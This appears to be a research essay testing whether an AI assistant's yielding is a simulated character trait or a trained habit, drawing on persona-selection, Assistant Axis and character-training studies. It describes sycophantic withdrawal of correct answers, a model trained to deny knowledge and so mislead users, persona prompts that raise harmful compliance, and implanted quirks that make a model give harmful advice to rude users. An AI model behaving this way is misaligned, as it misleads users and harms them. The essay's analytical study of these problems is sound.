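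As a simplified example, suppose that a model has only two versions of the assistant, a firm adviser and an obliging one. The firm adviser withdraws a correct answer after an objection 10 per cent of the time and praises a weak poem 10 per cent of the time. The obliging adviser withdraws the answer 80 per cent of the time and praises the poem 70 per cent of the time. Before training, the firm adviser has 80 per cent of the weight. The developers then train the model on examples in which the assistant withdraws a correct answer, none of which mentions poetry.

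| | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the obliging adviser (%) | 20 | 67 | 94 |
| Withdraws a correct answer (%) | 24 | 57 | 76 |
| Praises a weak poem (%) | 22 | 50 | 66 |

Real training changes a model far more gradually, but the bottom row shows the prediction specific to simulator accounts. The model praises more poems because withdrawing answers is evidence that the assistant is an obliging person. If training had only added a habit of withdrawing answers, the rate of praise would have stayed at 22 per cent.

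Marks and colleagues cite cases in which narrow training changed a model's behavior more broadly. Models trained to write insecure code began to say they wanted to harm people. Models trained to use archaic bird names sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example saying that the United States had 38 states. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader change didn't appear, which makes sense if doing what someone asked reveals little about one's character. The same test would work for yielding. A model trained to back down only when the user had asked it to, as in a rehearsal for a difficult meeting, shouldn't become more obliging in general.

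In Marks and colleagues' account, post-training leaves a range of versions of the assistant rather than one consistent character, and the conversation makes some of them more likely than others. A long prompt full of examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests can make it comply with the next one, and they explain this by treating the examples as overwhelming evidence about who the assistant is. They also allow for learning during post-training. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for using software tools, so the model has to learn that the assistant knows it.

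### What might lie behind the character

The persona selection model leaves open whether the character explains everything the assistant does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. In the operating system view, the language model only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters in it. In the shoggoth view, the language model has its own goals and plays the assistant for its own reasons.

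The router view falls between these, holding that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It normally plays Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but when the Olympics come up it switches to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The user is misled, although neither character lies. Capitulation could work the same way. A model might switch from a confident expert to a more obliging adviser whenever a user sounds displeased, without either character changing its mind.

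Simulator accounts also allow that the model may be simulating a whole story with the assistant in it. This would fit gpt-oss-120B's behavior if the model recognized the story from the name Asch in Bose's prompt.

Marks and colleagues tested whether the assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask an easy probability question if it landed heads or request a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the prompt, the model consistently favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while its base model was usually close to even.

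The result counts against the strictest operating system view, in which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor, because a predictor should give heads and tails equal odds. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have acquired preferences, that it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would like, or that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes.

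A similar test could show whether the tendency to yield is limited to the assistant character. Researchers could ask a base model and its post-trained version to write arguments between two strangers, and count how often the one who is right backs down. If this happened more often in the post-trained model's arguments, the tendency would extend to other characters the model writes.

*Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* applies the persona selection model to three common alignment techniques and concludes that each technique's effect depends on how much of the model's behaviour the character explains. That would hold for yielding too. Training a firmer character would reduce yielding much less if a router could swap that character for another.

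### Could the model explain any result?

A reader who commented on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that their evidence consists of explanations made after the fact. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better, so if training on it had left models harmless, the persona selection model could have explained that just as easily. The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

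One of the post's authors replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that in about a sixth of them, the code made files open to every user of the computer though nobody had asked for that. He argued that it doesn't matter that most bad code is innocent, only whether malicious behaviour becomes more common than it was before training. He added that the opposite result for the bird names would be hard to present as support. The reader accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but not the point about the code.

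The objection applies more strongly to yielding. If assistants give in to users, we can say that post-training selected an eager-to-please character, and if they stand firm against a group, we can say that it selected a knowledgeable one. Both findings fit a character who defers to customers but trusts its own judgment among colleagues. Such a character is plausible, but nobody proposed it before the results were known.

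Another commenter expects the account to become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This commenter thinks the distinction between the assistant and the underlying model will eventually break down. The author who replied suggested that something descended from the assistant might survive but resemble no character in the pre-training text, and the commenter agreed. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice the account becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition. The comparisons of base models with assistants mostly involve models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the account holds for the largest systems.

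### Moving the assistant from the inside

Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant lies near one end of the main dimension along which their 275 roles vary. The roles closest to it in internal activity included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer. The closest traits were calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and meticulous for Qwen, and strategic, patient and diplomatic for Llama. A diplomatic assistant might be expected to yield more than a methodical one, but Lu and colleagues didn't test how any of these assistants responded to disagreement.

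Researchers have tested what happens when a model moves towards or away from its default assistant character. They subtracted the average activity across the roles from the average activity of the default assistant to get a direction inside the model, which they call the Assistant Axis. Adding some of this direction at each token pushes the model towards the assistant, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

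Models told to be an economist or a lawyer usually kept describing themselves as AI. Pushing them away from the assistant made them more likely to take on the role completely. Qwen, for example, said it had been born in São Paulo when playing an economist. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues then used 1,100 prompts that cast the model as someone likely to comply with a harmful request, such as an eco-extremist. The three models gave harmful responses 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received the same kinds of request without a character. Pushing the models towards the assistant made harmful responses significantly less common, usually because the model redirected its answer to something harmless. In Qwen and Llama, intervening only when the activity fell below a typical level for the assistant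 cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

These results are the closest to evidence about obedience. They suggest that compliance with a harmful request depends heavily on which character is answering, and that the default assistant complies far less than characters chosen for their willingness. Versions of Milgram's experiment on language models cast the model as a teacher or a volunteer, which may therefore affect how much it obeys. But the comparison with Milgram is limited, because an eco-extremist who explains how to sabotage a business is acting on his own convictions, while Milgram's subjects often protested as they followed orders.

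Distance from the assistant is also a poor guide to behaviour. In another experiment, the model answered one question in a role and then received a harmful request. It tended to give more harmful responses in roles further from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But it gave them more often as the demon than as the angel, though the two were about equally far away.

Models can also drift from the assistant character during an ordinary conversation. Coding and writing tasks kept them close to it, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI drew them away. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, and much better than it predicted the change since the previous reply. Models also moved away when users accused them of hedging and of performing a routine about their training, which is a kind of objection. Lu and colleagues didn't test a plain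 "Are you sure?" about a factual answer. If that also moved models, some capitulation might come from a shift in character. But requests for technical explanations or for corrections to a text tended to keep models in place, so a short dispute over a fact may not move them far.

Lu and colleagues pushed two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, towards the assistant end of the axis they had found in the post-trained versions, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The push made the models write more often as therapists and consultants, and less often about a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often with words such as friendly, kind and helpful. The base models therefore seem to have been able to play an agreeable helper before post-training, but Lu and colleagues didn't check whether this helper would back down in an argument.

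### Characters that pass on their habits

A character account should also explain where the assistant gets its particular habits. *Story Imprinting* describes models trained on short stories about people, some of whom have quirks. In one set, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. After training, the assistant in Kimi K2.6 mentioned bees in about half of its conversations when a user told it not to do something, and crows in about a tenth. Swapping the animals showed that the assistant had picked up the helpful characters' habit, whichever animal it involved. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it followed the dismissive characters instead.

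The quirks could also be harmful. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, of which only 100 showed a helper giving subtly bad advice after an insult. It then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Capitulation follows a similar pattern, in which an otherwise helpful assistant changes its behaviour after a user does something unpleasant. If pre-training text contains many polite advisers who back down when a client complains, the assistant could have learned the habit from them.

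A character doesn't seem to have to be an AI to resemble the assistant. In preliminary experiments, stories about humans affected the assistant about as much as stories about AI characters did. GPT-4.1 also took on a quirk 49.6 per cent of the time when details such as a branded cup linked the characters to elite universities, and 21.7 per cent of the time when otherwise identical stories linked them to less prestigious ones. So the assistant's habits may come from people who share its manner and apparent background, whether or not they seem like chatbots.

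The researchers say their results may conflict with the persona selection model. The stories are in the third person and aren't about the assistant, so they provide no direct evidence of who it is. A tendency to bring up bees also doesn't suggest any coherent personality. They think the model may instead be matching patterns, producing the behaviour that followed in the stories when a helpful speaker and a certain trigger appear together. Marks and colleagues accept that a model can learn about the assistant from documents, such as repeated statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but those documents, unlike the stories, were about an assistant.

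This makes the distinction between a character and a trained habit less clear-cut. A habit can be arbitrary and still belong to one type of character, so that it disappears when a prompt replaces that character. The assistant's tendency to withdraw correct answers could be such a habit, in which case we could infer little from it about the rest of the assistant's personality.

Before any story training, Kimi K2.6 sometimes reversed its own safe advice when a user insulted it. The researchers checked some of these conversations by hand and concluded that the model had probably taken the insult as a rejection of the advice. They describe this as a form of sycophancy. Because the default assistant already behaved this way, it was harder to tell how much of Kimi's harmful advice came from the stories.

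### Training a character directly

Developers can also try to change the character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personalities, including sarcastic, loving, remorseful and sycophantic. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each personality. Another model, with these statements in its prompt, generated replies that the trained model was taught to prefer to its own. The trained model then generated a total of 12,000 reflections on itself and conversations with itself, and was trained on those too.

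To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues gave each model a choice of two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model judged which one it had adopted. Across 25,000 replies, these judgments produced a ranking of about 150 traits. After training, the desired traits rose in the ranking and opposing ones fell. The malicious personality, for example, became more argumentative and less remorseful. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. Post-training can therefore change many related traits at once and bring different models towards the same character.

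The trained personalities also held up better against prompts designed to break them than personalities assigned by a system prompt. This weakens one simple test of whether the assistant is a character, which is to give it a persona prompt and see whether its yielding rate changes. The rate might hardly change because training has fixed the character too firmly for the prompt to replace it, or because yielding is a habit that has nothing to do with character.

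Maiya and colleagues have released all 33 models, so other researchers could run Soffer's conformity task on them. The sycophantic personality flatters and agrees with users. If yielding comes from character, training a model to have this personality should also make it follow a wrong group of peers more often. If the training only creates a habit of agreeing with users, conformity to peers should stay about the same. The remorseful personality, which is timid and apologises too much, would be a useful comparison because it seems likely to back down without flattering anyone.

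### The predictions against the results

If yielding is a trait of the assistant character, giving the model a different character should change how often it yields. Demographic personas are a fair test because stating a race or gender doesn't tell the model whether to back down. When models solved problems with a partner, these personas changed GPT-4o's rate of yielding only slightly, but every one of them raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Gemini's rate should not have changed if yielding worked the same way for every character.

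Other results fit less easily. Shah and colleagues tried agreeable personas with Llama 3.1 8B, and nearly all of them agreed with users less than the default assistant did. If the default's readiness to agree came from a generally agreeable nature, those personas should have shared it. The readiness looks more like a habit tied to the assistant in particular.

A character account also predicts that yielding should change along with related traits, but post-training moved capitulation and conformity in opposite directions. This is easy to explain if the two are separate habits, because training would shape each one separately. A single character could also produce this pattern by being polite to users and confident among peers.

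Agreeable personas conformed more but obeyed less. This is easier to explain if the model is simulating a character, because a kind person might agree with colleagues about the length of a line and still refuse to hurt a stranger. If conformity and obedience were separate habits, there would be no particular reason for agreeableness to increase one and reduce the other.

If the character came from pre-training, the base model should already yield in some form. Deference to claims and conformity to peers fit this prediction, but giving in to an objection that comes with no argument looks like a habit added later. Marks and colleagues could reply that the right comparison is with a base model playing an assistant, since without that role it might be writing as anyone. They could also say that post-training refined the character, but that would make the prediction much weaker, because the yielding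 could then come from almost anywhere.

A better test would use a base model with example dialogues that show a helpful assistant but no disagreements. If the next user objected to a correct answer and the assistant gave in, the association between helpfulness and backing down must have come from pre-training. If the assistant kept its answer, post-training would be the more likely source. Researchers would have to keep apologies out of the examples, because the model might copy them.

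### Why the assistant's position settles little

Comparing the default assistant's yielding rate with those of other personas doesn't settle whether the assistant is also a character. A rate within their range wouldn't prove that it is, and a rate outside the range could mean only that the assistant is an unusually compliant character. Lu and colleagues found it at the edge of the main dimension of personality but didn't conclude that it wasn't a character.

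A habit can also leave the position unchanged. If post-training makes every character 20 percentage points more likely to yield, the lowest, highest and default rates all rise by 20 points. The differences between these rates stay the same, and the position depends only on those differences. The table shows this and two other possibilities, using invented rates.

| What post-training does | Lowest persona (%) | Highest persona (%) | Assistant (%) | Position |
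|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 45 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Adds a habit to every character | 25 | 65 | 35 | 0.25 |
| Selects a more obliging assistant | 5 | 45 | 35 | 0.75 |
| Adds a habit that any persona prompt switches off | 5 | 45 | 35 | 0.75 |

The clearest alternative to a character account is a habit of yielding that affects every character, and we can't detect it from the assistant's position among those characters. The assistant also has the same position whether it is obliging or the model has a habit of yielding that persona prompts switch off, although its personality has changed only in the first case.

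To detect a habit shared by every character, researchers would have to give the same personas to a base model and its post-trained version. A similar rise in every persona's rate of yielding would point to a shared habit, while a rise in the assistant's rate alone would fit either of the last two rows of the table. To tell those rows apart, researchers could measure something that post-training had not directly rewarded, such as praise for weak poems. If that had risen too, the assistant would probably have become more obliging in general. Post-training also makes models firmer, which could hide a general habit of yielding in the rates, so the comparison should use the push that Yao and colleagues measured.
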